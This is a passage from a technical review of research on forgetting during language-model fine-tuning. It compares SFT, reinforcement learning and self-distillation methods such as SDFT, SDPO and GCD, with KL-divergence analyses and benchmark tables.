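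The pooled correlation of 0.52 understates how well KL predicts forgetting within a single task, because KL scales differ widely between tasks. Llama 3.2 1B moved 70.6 nats under GRPO on Countdown with no forgetting, while Qwen moved 3.0 nats on MMLU and lost 14 points. Within each task, the same table gives a correlation of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation is based on six runs, and much of it comes from GRPO being low on both KL and forgetting. The data support using KL to tell RL from SFT on a given task, but not to rank two SFT datasets or compare tasks.

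### One peak or two

The usual labels suggest that SFT should forget less than RL, because forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking. To explain why the experiments went the other way, Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves on a line. The target has an old peak, which stands for earlier abilities, and a new peak for the task in training:

$$\pi^*(y) = 0.75\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,-3,\,1) + 0.25\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,3.5,\,0.7)$$

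where the numbers in each $\mathcal{N}$ are the mean and the standard deviation. Retention is the share of the old peak that the model's curve still covers:

$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{0.75} \int \min\{\,0.75\,p_{\text{old}}(y),\ \pi_\theta(y)\,\}\,dy$$

A similar score measures coverage of the new peak, and training stops once that score has risen by 0.9.

If the model is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak, it cannot cover both peaks well. Forward KL heavily penalises giving low probability to the new data, so the curve widens as it moves and keeps some overlap with the old peak. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples and penalises any that fall between the peaks, so the curve stays narrower and loses more of its overlap with the old peak. Retention fell by 0.64 with forward KL and by 0.70 with reverse KL.

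The result changes if the model has two bell curves, one near the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5, three units short of the new peak. Under reverse KL, samples from the old curve already fall where the target probability is high, so that curve stays largely intact while the smaller one moves to the new peak. Under forward KL, the new data lie far out in the tail of the smaller curve. That curve first widens towards them, then probability moves out of the old curve to help cover them, and retention falls by 0.12.

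Reverse KL therefore preserves the old peak only if the model can represent both peaks at once and the new one is close enough to reach. When the team increased the distance the smaller curve had to move from 4 to 6 units, reverse KL also caused forgetting.

A language model can represent many kinds of answer, so the two-curve case is the closer analogy, though a loose one. The simulation has no prompts, and its old and new behaviours compete for the same probability. In the experiments, MATH problems and Countdown puzzles are different prompts, and they compete only because the model uses the same weights for both. The source of the simulation's forward-KL samples is also unclear, because the main text of *Retaining by Doing* says they come from the new peak alone, while its appendix gives the full two-peak target. If the samples contained no old behaviour, that could explain some of the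 forgetting, as in Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's simplest case.

### Rewriting the answers before training

Training on a model's own text, generated once, gave better results in earlier work. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite the answers in a training set, then trained it on the rewritten set with ordinary SFT. The model received each instruction with its original answer and wrote its own response, using that answer as a guide. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the original and restored the original answer if they differed.

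Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA. The table gives percentage scores on function calls (OpenFunctions), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). It then gives the share of safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix, and the AlpacaEval win rate, measured here against an older OpenAI model.

| Training set | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval | Safe under jailbreak | Win rate |
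|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Function calls, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Function calls, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics, original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Programming, original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Programming, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

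Rewriting kept or improved the gain on the trained task in two cases out of three and reduced it by 0.6 points in the third. After training on function calls or mathematics, the win rate recovered completely. But training on rewritten programming answers still cut the function-call score from 19.6% to 8.0%, and training on rewritten mathematics still left the model much easier to jailbreak than before. The safety test is crude because it looks for refusal keywords, but it measures safety separately, unlike the Princeton average. Scores on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU barely changed with either kind of text.

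To check that the wording was responsible, Yang and colleagues varied the proportion of rewritten answers in the training set. As the proportion rose, the trained model's responses stayed closer to the original model's and its scores improved. The method also helped Llama 3 8B, a stronger model, but less so on most tests. After training on function calls, its GSM8K score fell from 81.6% to 77.8% with the original answers and to 79.5% with the rewritten ones.

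These results are compatible with the Princeton findings because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that the model's own wording worked better than another writer's text. Chen and colleagues found that the model's fresh answers worked better than its older ones. The advantage of the model's own wording is less consistent, though. In the Princeton runs, answers the model generated once beat the larger model's answers only half the time.

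Training length may explain part of that inconsistency. Yang and colleagues used at most 10,000 examples for each of these three tasks, whereas the Princeton datasets could contain five answers to each of more than 10,000 prompts. Text generated once stays nearly on-policy in a short run but becomes more off-policy as training continues. Yang and colleagues found that forgetting grew with the number of examples, but neither team varied training length and the age of the text independently.

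Rewriting can also teach a model things that filtered samples cannot. If a model fails a problem on all five attempts, the filtered dataset will contain no answer to that problem, but the model can often rewrite a correct solution it is given. However, the rewritten text no longer follows the distribution the model would produce from the question alone.

Training on a model's own answers to old prompts can also protect old skills directly. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the latest checkpoint answers prompts from earlier tasks, a scorer selects the best answers, and these are mixed with the new task's data for the next stage of SFT. The replayed answers pull the model back towards that checkpoint on the prompts where it would otherwise forget. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model can replace its original pretraining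 data for this purpose with no loss of performance, and that replay allows high learning rates without significant forgetting. Some forgetting is still unavoidable if the model lacks the capacity to hold both old and new material.

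## A model taught by itself with a worked example in view

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani, Hübotter and Agrawal, posted January 2026, ICML 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The model writes an answer without seeing the expert's, then is trained to match, on that text, the probabilities it assigns with the expert's answer in view. Yang and colleagues' method also shows the model the expert's answer, but trains on a rewritten version of it. Shenfeld and Agrawal had also worked on *RL's Razor*, and SDFT aims for the low forgetting of RL on tasks that have expert answers but no reward.

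### One model with two prompts

Each training example pairs a question $x$ with an expert's answer $c$. The student gets only the question and generates an answer $y$. The teacher is a copy of the same model with both the question and the expert's answer in its prompt. At each position in $y$, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation, except that the teacher's advantage comes from its prompt instead of its size or training.

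Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\theta$ are the student's weights and $\phi$ the teacher's. This is forward KL at each token, averaged over the student's text.

The SDFT team's theory uses reverse KL instead. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model $\pi_0$, reverse KL over whole answers satisfies

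$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, c)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is a reward with a KL penalty. The expert's answer serves as the reward function, because an answer gets a high reward if the original model assigns it a much higher probability with the expert's answer in context. The penalty keeps the student close to the original model.

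The SDFT experiments appear to have used reverse KL too. The paper's appendix describes computing reverse KL over the whole vocabulary at each token of the student's text. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the released code also used reverse KL. They switched it to forward KL for their own comparisons. The choice matters because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it barely raises tokens that the student considers unlikely. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.90, the student gives it 0.01, and both give the remaining probability to the same wrong token. The push on the correct token's logit is +0.89 with forward KL and only +0.07 with reverse KL.

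After each step, the teacher's weights move between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's. The student learned less from a frozen teacher in the SDFT team's tests, but the difference did not appear when Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* repeated the tool-use experiment with the team's code. In that repeat, the student scored 68.0% with a moving teacher and 67.0% with a frozen one, a difference of one test question.

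### The teacher's accuracy and distance

SDFT depends on the expert's answer making the model more accurate without changing much else about its behaviour. The team checked this on tool use, where the model must write a correct call to a software tool. The original model was right 42% of the time. With the expert's answer in its prompt, it was always right, although it could have copied the call from it.

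The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the expert's answers. Having the expert's answer in context therefore moved the model about half as far as training on it did. If a solution closer to the original model does less damage, as *RL's Razor* argues, this teacher should be a safer target than the expert's text.

### Old skills and new ones

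The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three tasks: chemistry questions, tool use and open-ended medical questions. The team measured retention as the average score on the six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*. They also tested the Thinking Machines repair, which follows SFT with on-policy distillation from the original model. Each cell shows accuracy on the new task, then the average on the old benchmarks.

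| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on every task and kept the average score on older benchmarks within a point of the original model's. In the chemistry run, however, its IFEval score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, and gains in programming and common sense offset most of that drop in the average. SFT cut the IFEval score much further, to 35.3%.

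The team chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task, a practice Joshi and colleagues criticise. In their own tool-use experiment, gentler SFT kept far more of the old skills, so better settings might close much of the retention gap in the table. The choice of settings wouldn't explain SDFT's higher accuracy on the new tasks, because the team had already tuned SFT for that.

In the skill-learning experiments, SDFT also raised pass@k for every $k$ up to 128, so the gain did not come only from greater consistency on problems the student could already solve.

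### New facts and the teacher's extra information

The team tested new knowledge using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from the articles. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, and required the model to use a fact in a form it hadn't been trained on.

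| Method | Strict accuracy | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

The result on indirect questions is some of the best evidence that SDFT helps new learning carry over. But the comparison with SFT is uneven, because the SDFT teacher saw the article as well as the answer, while SFT used only the question and answer. When the team removed the article from the teacher's prompt, SDFT's strict accuracy fell to 37%, less than half of SFT's. When the teacher had the article but no answer, it was 75%. (These values come from the paper's chart; a sentence in the accompanying text puts the two in the opposite order.) Much of SDFT's advantage on new facts may come from the extra information in the teacher's prompt.

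### Keeping long reasoning

Expert datasets often contain final answers without the reasoning behind them. SFT on such data teaches a reasoning model to stop producing long reasoning. The team trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical answers without reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| SDFT | 43.7% | 4,180 |

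SFT made the model worse at the task it was being trained on, while SDFT raised its score by 12.5 points and kept most of the length of its reasoning. According to the team, the reasoning stays long because the teacher is the same reasoning model, so it still assigns high probability to long reasoning even with a short answer in its prompt.

### Three tasks in a row

In another experiment, the team trained one model on all three skills in sequence. With SFT, each skill declined soon after training moved to the next, but with SDFT the model kept the earlier skills while it learned each new one.

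Thinking Machines ran a two-task version, tool use and then science, on the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with LoRA. The results depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Method and learning rate | Tool use after the first task | Tool use after the second | Science after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 0.0005 | 67.0% | 68.0% | 63.7% |
| SDFT, 0.0005 | 66.0% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| SFT, 0.001 | 69.1% | 8.2% | 64.7% |
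| SDFT, 0.001 | 67.0% | 35.1% | 60.8% |

At the lower learning rate, SFT preserved all of the model's tool-use skill, while SDFT lost four points. At the higher rate, both caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused more. SDFT did better in the first stage, where training on tool use at the lower rate reduced the science score by 17 points with SFT and didn't reduce it with SDFT. SDFT seems to make retention less sensitive to the learning rate, but it doesn't guarantee retention. *Denser ≠ Better* found that a related form of self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO.

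### One teacher used in three ways

SDFT differs from SFT on expert answers in both its teacher and the text it trains on. If the teacher is accurate and close to the original model, perhaps the student could learn equally well from text that the teacher wrote in advance. The SDFT team tested this on tool use by using the same kind of teacher, with the expert's answer in its prompt, in three ways:

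| Version | Who writes the training text | Target at each token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT from the teacher | The teacher, in advance | The token the teacher sampled |
| Offline distillation | The teacher, in advance | The teacher's full distribution |
| SDFT | The student, during training | The teacher's full distribution |

Neither offline version matched SDFT. Offline distillation improved on standard SFT but stayed below SDFT throughout training. The team plots the results over about 2,000 generated answers but gives no final scores for the two offline versions. The appendix reports 70.6% for SDFT and 63.2% for SFT on the expert's own answers. If offline distillation finished between those scores, as the team's description suggests, changing the text added less than 7.4 points.

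The first two versions get their text from the same source, so any difference between them must come from the target. When samples are limited, the teacher's full distribution is a less noisy target.

Offline distillation and SDFT both train the student on the teacher's full distributions, but offline distillation uses text written by the teacher, while SDFT uses text written by the student. The teacher has already seen the right tool call, so its own text rarely contains a bad one. A student trained on that text gets little practice with the mistakes it makes when it works alone. In SDFT, if the student starts to write the wrong tool name, the teacher's probabilities at that point can show it how to recover. The result is what one would expect if training on the student's own mistakes helps.

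But SDFT also uses new text at every step, while offline distillation uses a fixed set. A run in which the teacher wrote new answers at every step would have separated the benefit of new text from the benefit of the student's own text. The Princeton comparison of frozen and refreshed answers lacks this control too.

The experiment also measures only how well the student learned tool use, not how each version affected older skills, so it cannot show whether KL matching on fixed text would have preserved them equally well. It used one model and one task, with a small test. Zhu and colleagues, who use the same dataset, list 97 test questions, so a single score near 70% has a standard error of almost five points. All versions answer the same questions, so the standard error of the difference between two versions is probably smaller, but a gap of a few points could still be chance.

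The replication by Thinking Machines is another reason for caution. Using the SDFT team's code and the same Qwen model, Thinking Machines got 68.0% on tool use with SDFT and 66.0% with SFT. That two-point gap amounts to two questions, and the original paper reports a gap of more than seven points. After this training, the SFT model scored slightly higher on science than the SDFT model, 36.9% against 33.3%.

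### Soft targets on the expert's text

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tried a fourth arrangement, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD). Like SDFT, it puts the expert's answer in the teacher's prompt and uses the teacher's full distributions as targets. But the student trains on the expert's text, as in SFT, and neither teacher nor student generates text during training. SFT and GCD therefore differ only in the target, so comparing them is a cleaner test of hard against soft targets than any in the SDFT paper.

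The table shows tool-use accuracy, followed by the average on five older benchmarks.

| Model | Original | SFT | GCD | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 71.1 / 57.7 | 60.8 / 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 | 35.1 / 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 64.9 / 61.2 | 63.9 / 59.1 |

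Soft targets improved learning by one to eight points in every model, but improved retention by less than a point. Three of the four models retained more when trained on their own text, but they also learned less of the new task. Llama was worse at tool use after SDFT than before training. Qwen3-8B-Base, the fourth model, retained less, and its IFEval score fell to 17.1% under SDFT, compared with 33.1% under SFT.

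Making the targets less certain does not by itself explain GCD's gains over SFT. Zhu and colleagues spread a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, which improved tool use by three points at most and sometimes lowered it. The teacher instead spreads probability over alternatives that fit the context, such as "mass" for "weight". At positions where the teacher was unsure, the SFT model gave the expert's token an average probability of 0.94, the GCD model 0.86 and the teacher 0.55. GCD thus preserved some of the model's probability on alternatives, but judging by the benchmarks, this did little for its other skills.

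The methods differed most clearly on news from after the models' training cutoff, where SFT reached 36% to 48% accuracy and GCD 38% to 46%, while SDFT never passed 11%. Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates for SDFT, but none brought its accuracy close to GCD's. They argue that a student with no knowledge of the subject writes wrong answers, and that the teacher's probabilities on those answers are a poor guide.

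The two tests gave the teacher different information, which may explain why this result differs from the 89% that the SDFT team reported on new facts. The news dataset supplies a short answer to each question but no article. When the SDFT team ran their test without the article, accuracy was 37%, so both studies suggest that SDFT needs a teacher with more than a bare answer when the subject is new. The direction of the KL also affected accuracy on the news questions, which fell from 38.0% to 11.0% when Zhu and colleagues changed GCD from forward to reverse KL on the smallest Qwen model.

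### Which steps a hint changes

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theory of why a hint might preserve old reasoning that a full solution would overwrite. They model reasoning as a walk through a network of states, each representing a statement or an expression. States that differ only by routine manipulation form a cluster. Before training, the model already makes the easy moves within a cluster well, but it rarely makes the difficult, essential moves between clusters.

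In their version of self-distillation, the hint lists only the difficult steps of a correct solution. They prove that training with this hint changes the model's choices only at the states where those steps begin. SFT on the full solution changes the model's choices at every state along the path.

Suppose an old task and a new one both reach the equation $2x + 4 = 10$, where the old solution divides by 2 and the new one subtracts 4. SFT on the new solution makes the model more likely to subtract here and less likely to divide. If the model represents the two tasks in overlapping ways, this change carries over to the old task and can steer the model away from a solution that worked. In self-distillation, a hint about a later, harder step doesn't change this choice. Under their assumptions, self-distillation learns a series of tasks without forgetting, while SFT can forget.

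The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that related tasks always have the same difficult step from a given state, so they can conflict only over the easy steps, which the hint doesn't change. It also assumes that the original model already chooses the easy steps well and gives every difficult step a nonzero probability. Preserving the easy steps also preserves the mistakes in them, and the theorem's accuracy bound includes an error term for these mistakes that further training doesn't remove.

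SDFT also matches this theory less closely than it may appear to. Its teacher is given a complete expert answer, including the routine steps and the expert's wording, and its probabilities can change anywhere in the text. The theory predicts that hints limited to the essential steps would cause less forgetting than full answers, but the SDFT experiments have not tested this.

### Limits of the method

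The teacher can teach only what the model can infer from the expert's answer. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored 3.3 points below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 4.0 points above with the 7-billion model and 6.9 above with the 14-billion one. The SDFT team attributes this to larger models learning better from examples in their prompts. Factors other than size also matter, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama did worst in Zhu and colleagues' tool-use test.

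SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and about four times as long, because the student has to generate an answer for every training example. But it generates only one answer per prompt, while GRPO needs a group of them.

The student can also learn habits that make sense only with the teacher's prompt. It sometimes opens an answer with "Based on the text" when it has been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly removes these phrases, though the team considers this a makeshift fix.

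Staying close to the original model is a disadvantage when the aim is to change its behaviour a lot. The team had difficulty training a model that answered directly to reason step by step. An example in the prompt may not be enough to make such a model reason this way, in which case the student has little to learn from the teacher.

Another weakness is that nothing in the loss ties the student to its starting point once the teacher's weights begin to move. Khamis and colleagues add a second term, $\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, computed against a frozen copy of the original model at each token of the student's text. They also replace the teacher's distribution with a compromise proportional to

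$$\pi_\theta(v)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_\phi(v)^{\lambda}$$

for each token $v$, where $\lambda = 0$ gives the student's distribution and $\lambda = 1$ gives the teacher's. The program chooses $\lambda$ separately at each position, so that the target contains a set amount of the teacher's information and otherwise stays as close to the student as possible.

Across four models and two tasks, this version learned more than SDFT in seven of eight cases and matched it in the other. On the older benchmarks, 73% of its scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. The frozen copy still acts only on answers to the new task's questions, so it can protect other skills only through the weights they share with the new task.

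## Self-distillation over a sequence of tasks: forgetting, narrowing and collapse

SDFT needs an expert's answer to every training question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) removed that requirement with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In SDPO, the teacher's extra information comes from the model's own correct attempts, or from error messages when its code fails.

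For each question, the student writes a group of attempts and a program checks them. The teacher is the same model, prompted with a correct attempt from the group if there is one, or otherwise with the output of the failed tests. SDPO then applies on-policy distillation to the student's original attempt. In one example, the student wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. With that feedback in the prompt, the model's probabilities changed mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range. SDPO can also use error messages to learn from a group in which every attempt fails, which GRPO cannot do.

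Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems, then measured forgetting with IFEval, a harder version of MMLU, and two sets of open-ended requests, for which another language model scored the responses. For comparison, they ran SFT on correct answers that the self-teacher had written.

| Training | Programming | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | Average of the four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
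| None | 27.9% | 83.9% | 62.5% | 43.5% |
| SFT on the self-teacher's answers | 42.7% | 83.7% | 61.9% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 82.2% | 62.3% | 41.8% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 83.2% | 62.9% | 42.4% |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least, but the differences in forgetting are small. SDPO lost 1.1 points on average, GRPO 1.7 and SFT 2.1. The experiment also covers only one task, whereas developers often add several skills one after another.

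### Four tasks in a row

Wang and colleagues tested SDPO on a longer sequence in *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. The SDPO teacher had a correct solution in its prompt. In one version the teacher's weights were frozen, and in another they moved 5% of the way towards the student's after every step. The last column of the table shows the average across ten benchmarks.

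| Method | After training on | AIME | Science | Tool use | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.7% | 50.5% | 48.9% | 56.4% | 61.6% |
| GRPO | Mathematics | 44.7% | 51.3% | 50.5% | 60.7% | 64.5% |
| GRPO | All four | 57.3% | 61.9% | 57.7% | 64.7% | 69.9% |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | Mathematics | 56.4% | 47.4% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | + science | 49.3% | 65.7% | 48.5% | 58.4% | 67.0% |
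| SDPO, frozen teacher | + tool use | 41.1% | 70.4% | 37.4% | 56.4% | 59.0% |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | + programming | 34.4% | 70.7% | 9.9% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| SDPO, 5% teacher | Mathematics | 34.4% | 45.0% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 60.6% |
| SDPO, 5% teacher | + science | 21.3% | 76.4% | 30.2% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| SDPO, 5% teacher | + tool use | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

With a frozen teacher, SDPO scored almost 12 points higher than GRPO on AIME after the mathematics stage, then lost nearly all of that gain. GRPO finished above the starting model on all ten benchmarks. With the moving teacher, SDPO collapsed during the third stage.

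Apart from any forgetting, training with the frozen teacher on the first two tasks made the model worse at learning the third, tool use. In the table, its tool-use score fell from 48.5% to 37.4% during the stage that trained tool use. When Wang and colleagues used the same method to train the original model on tool use alone, the score rose from 48.9% to 55.5%.

The AIME scores may also exaggerate how much mathematical ability the model gained and lost. Training on tool use alone raised the AIME score by 15 points, so part of the gain probably came from something more general, such as finishing an answer within the length limit. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the frozen-teacher model ended at 77.4%, still above its starting score of 73.9%.

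Results varied between models. After three stages with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average over eight benchmarks had risen from 51.6% to 71.8% with GRPO, but had fallen to 11.6% with frozen-teacher SDPO and to zero with SFT. After all four stages with Olmo-3-7B-Think, the average had risen from 46.0% to 59.9% with GRPO and was almost unchanged, at 45.6%, with SDPO. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, ranks SFT as causing the most forgetting, followed by self-distillation and then RL with sparse rewards. The Qwen Instruct results fit that ranking, but in Hübotter and colleagues' table GRPO caused slightly more forgetting than SDPO.

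Some of the lowest scores reflect broken formatting as well as lost knowledge. After the mathematics stage, the Qwen Instruct model trained with SDPO scored 3.0% on MMLU-Redux, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to produce an answer the scoring program could read.

The comparison with GRPO is also uneven. SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per step, for the same number of steps. The learning rates followed Hübotter and colleagues' settings, which suited single-task training. Since a high learning rate can cause severe forgetting under both SFT and SDFT, GRPO's advantage over SDPO might shrink if each used its best settings for retention.

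### How a moving teacher amplifies mistakes

The collapsed model endlessly repeated the formatting command that draws a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts had asked for that box, while the tool-use prompts required a different format. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop between student and teacher. If the student starts to overuse the command, the teacher also assigns it a higher probability as the teacher's weights move towards the student's, and the next update makes the student use it even more. SDPO trains on every token of the output, so it can reinforce a frequent token many times in one answer.

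The divergence between student and teacher fell sharply during the collapse because both models had developed the same fault. Low divergence from a teacher that is also changing is therefore not evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

Changing the task order only partly helped. When programming replaced tool use as the third stage, the model still scored 17.1% on AIME, but its tool-use score fell to 0.7%. With tool use third as before, training on a random quarter of the tokens left the average at 23.5% instead of near zero.

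*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar loop in another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Self-distillation trained the student to answer more confidently, and a teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step became more confident in turn. Answers became shorter, and performance fell further than with a fixed teacher.

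A teacher that follows the student slowly can still be useful. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, accuracy peaked at 36.1% when the teacher always had the student's latest weights, and training eventually diverged. The peak was 48.8% with a frozen teacher, 49.3% with one that moved 1% toward the student per step, and 50.6% with a mixture of the original and current teachers' probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that the best rate depended on the task. For mathematics, 1% gave the highest average and 5% the lowest, while for tool use the frozen teacher did best.

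### Refreshing the teacher, then freezing it

Wang and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a newer teacher without continuous movement by updating the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between. Ten steps at 5% replace $1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%$ of the teacher's weights, so they compared a 5% update at every step with a single 40% update every ten steps. The scores below are from training on mathematics alone, with an average over five benchmarks.

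| Teacher | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7% | 67.4% |
| Frozen throughout | 56.4% | 71.9% |
| Fully replaced every ten steps | 57.5% | 72.9% |
| Moved 5% every step | 34.4% | 65.3% |
| Moved 40% every ten steps | 55.0% | 71.8% |

Freezing the teacher between updates removed almost all the damage, even though the teacher moved at the same overall rate. During each interval, the student's latest mistakes didn't enter the teacher's weights, so the teacher could still correct them. These runs tested stability within only one task, so they don't show whether the schedule protects earlier skills over a sequence of tasks.

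The repair can also fail if training runs longer. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with different schedules for updating the teacher. After 100 steps, replacing the teacher with a copy of the student every 50 steps gave the best accuracy, 75.5%, against 69.7% for a frozen teacher and 71.3% for one that moved 4% per step. Some of these differences may be noise, since replacing it every 20 steps gave only 62.9%. But in a 300-step run, training on the 50-step schedule collapsed at step 189 and accuracy fell to zero. Guo and colleagues argue that a scheduled update copied the student while it was drifting, and the teacher then reinforced the faulty behaviour.

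The proposed rule replaces the teacher only after a minimum interval, and only if the student's average reward has risen and none of its recent outputs is unusually long. With this rule, the program replaced the teacher three times in 300 steps, and the model finished at 80.6%, compared with 71.3% for the 4% teacher.

### Damage to moderately related tasks

Wang and colleagues found that SDPO lowered scores most on tests that were moderately similar to the training task, as measured by comparing numerical representations of the prompts. After training on mathematics with a frozen teacher, the model gained 10.4 points on another mathematics test but lost 4.2 on GPQA's science questions and 7.1 on logic puzzles. Training on science, whose prompts were less similar to the logic puzzles than the mathematics prompts were, raised the puzzle score by 8.2 points.

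They argue that a closely related task benefits from the new behaviour and a distant one is largely unaffected, while a moderately related task is similar enough to the training task for its answers to change, but not enough for the change to help. The pattern rests on few tests, though, and four of the six examples of forgetting they list are from GPQA, so it may have more to do with GPQA than with similarity in general. Still, SDPO with a frozen teacher lowered GPQA scores by 1.3 to 4.2 points after training on each of the four subjects, while GRPO lowered them by less than a point.

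Averaging the mathematics-trained model's weights equally with those of the original restored 3.5 of the 4.2 points lost on GPQA, but lowered the AIME score by 4.8 points.

### The argument from excess KL

Wang and colleagues explain the forgetting by comparing two models with the same accuracy. One is a student that matches its teacher exactly. The other is the model closest to the original at that accuracy, which keeps the original's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones. A teacher with a solution in its prompt may change those relative probabilities as well as the total share of correct answers.

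Let $P$ be the student's distribution over answers, $\alpha$ its accuracy, $\pi_0$ the original model, and $Q$ the nearest model with accuracy $\alpha$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(P^+ \,\|\, \pi_0^+) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(P^- \,\|\, \pi_0^-)$$

where $+$ and $-$ mark the distributions within the correct and the wrong answers. The left-hand side is the excess KL. Wang and colleagues write it as a sum over tokens, which is equivalent by the chain rule.

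In the earlier example, the original model gives the correct answers A and B 40% and 10% of the time. The nearest model with 90% accuracy gives them 72% and 18% of the time, and is 0.37 nats from the original. A teacher with answer B in its prompt might instead give A 18% of the time and B 72%. A student that copies this teacher is just as accurate as the nearest model but is 1.12 nats from the original. The additional 0.75 nats come entirely from the changed mix of correct answers.

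This part of the argument is proved, but the identity holds for every model with accuracy $\alpha$, including one trained with GRPO, so it does not show that SDPO moves further than GRPO. That conclusion requires assuming that GRPO ends closer to $Q$, and ordinary gradient steps do not reach $Q$ exactly even in this small example.

Wang and colleagues also assume that, among models with equal accuracy on the new task, a larger forward KL on that task always means more forgetting. Experiments have found such correlations, some of them weak, but not a strict rule. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, GRPO changed the model's weights and answers less than SDPO did, which fits their argument. But GRPO also used a lower learning rate, which could have produced the same difference.

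### Common solutions displace rare ones

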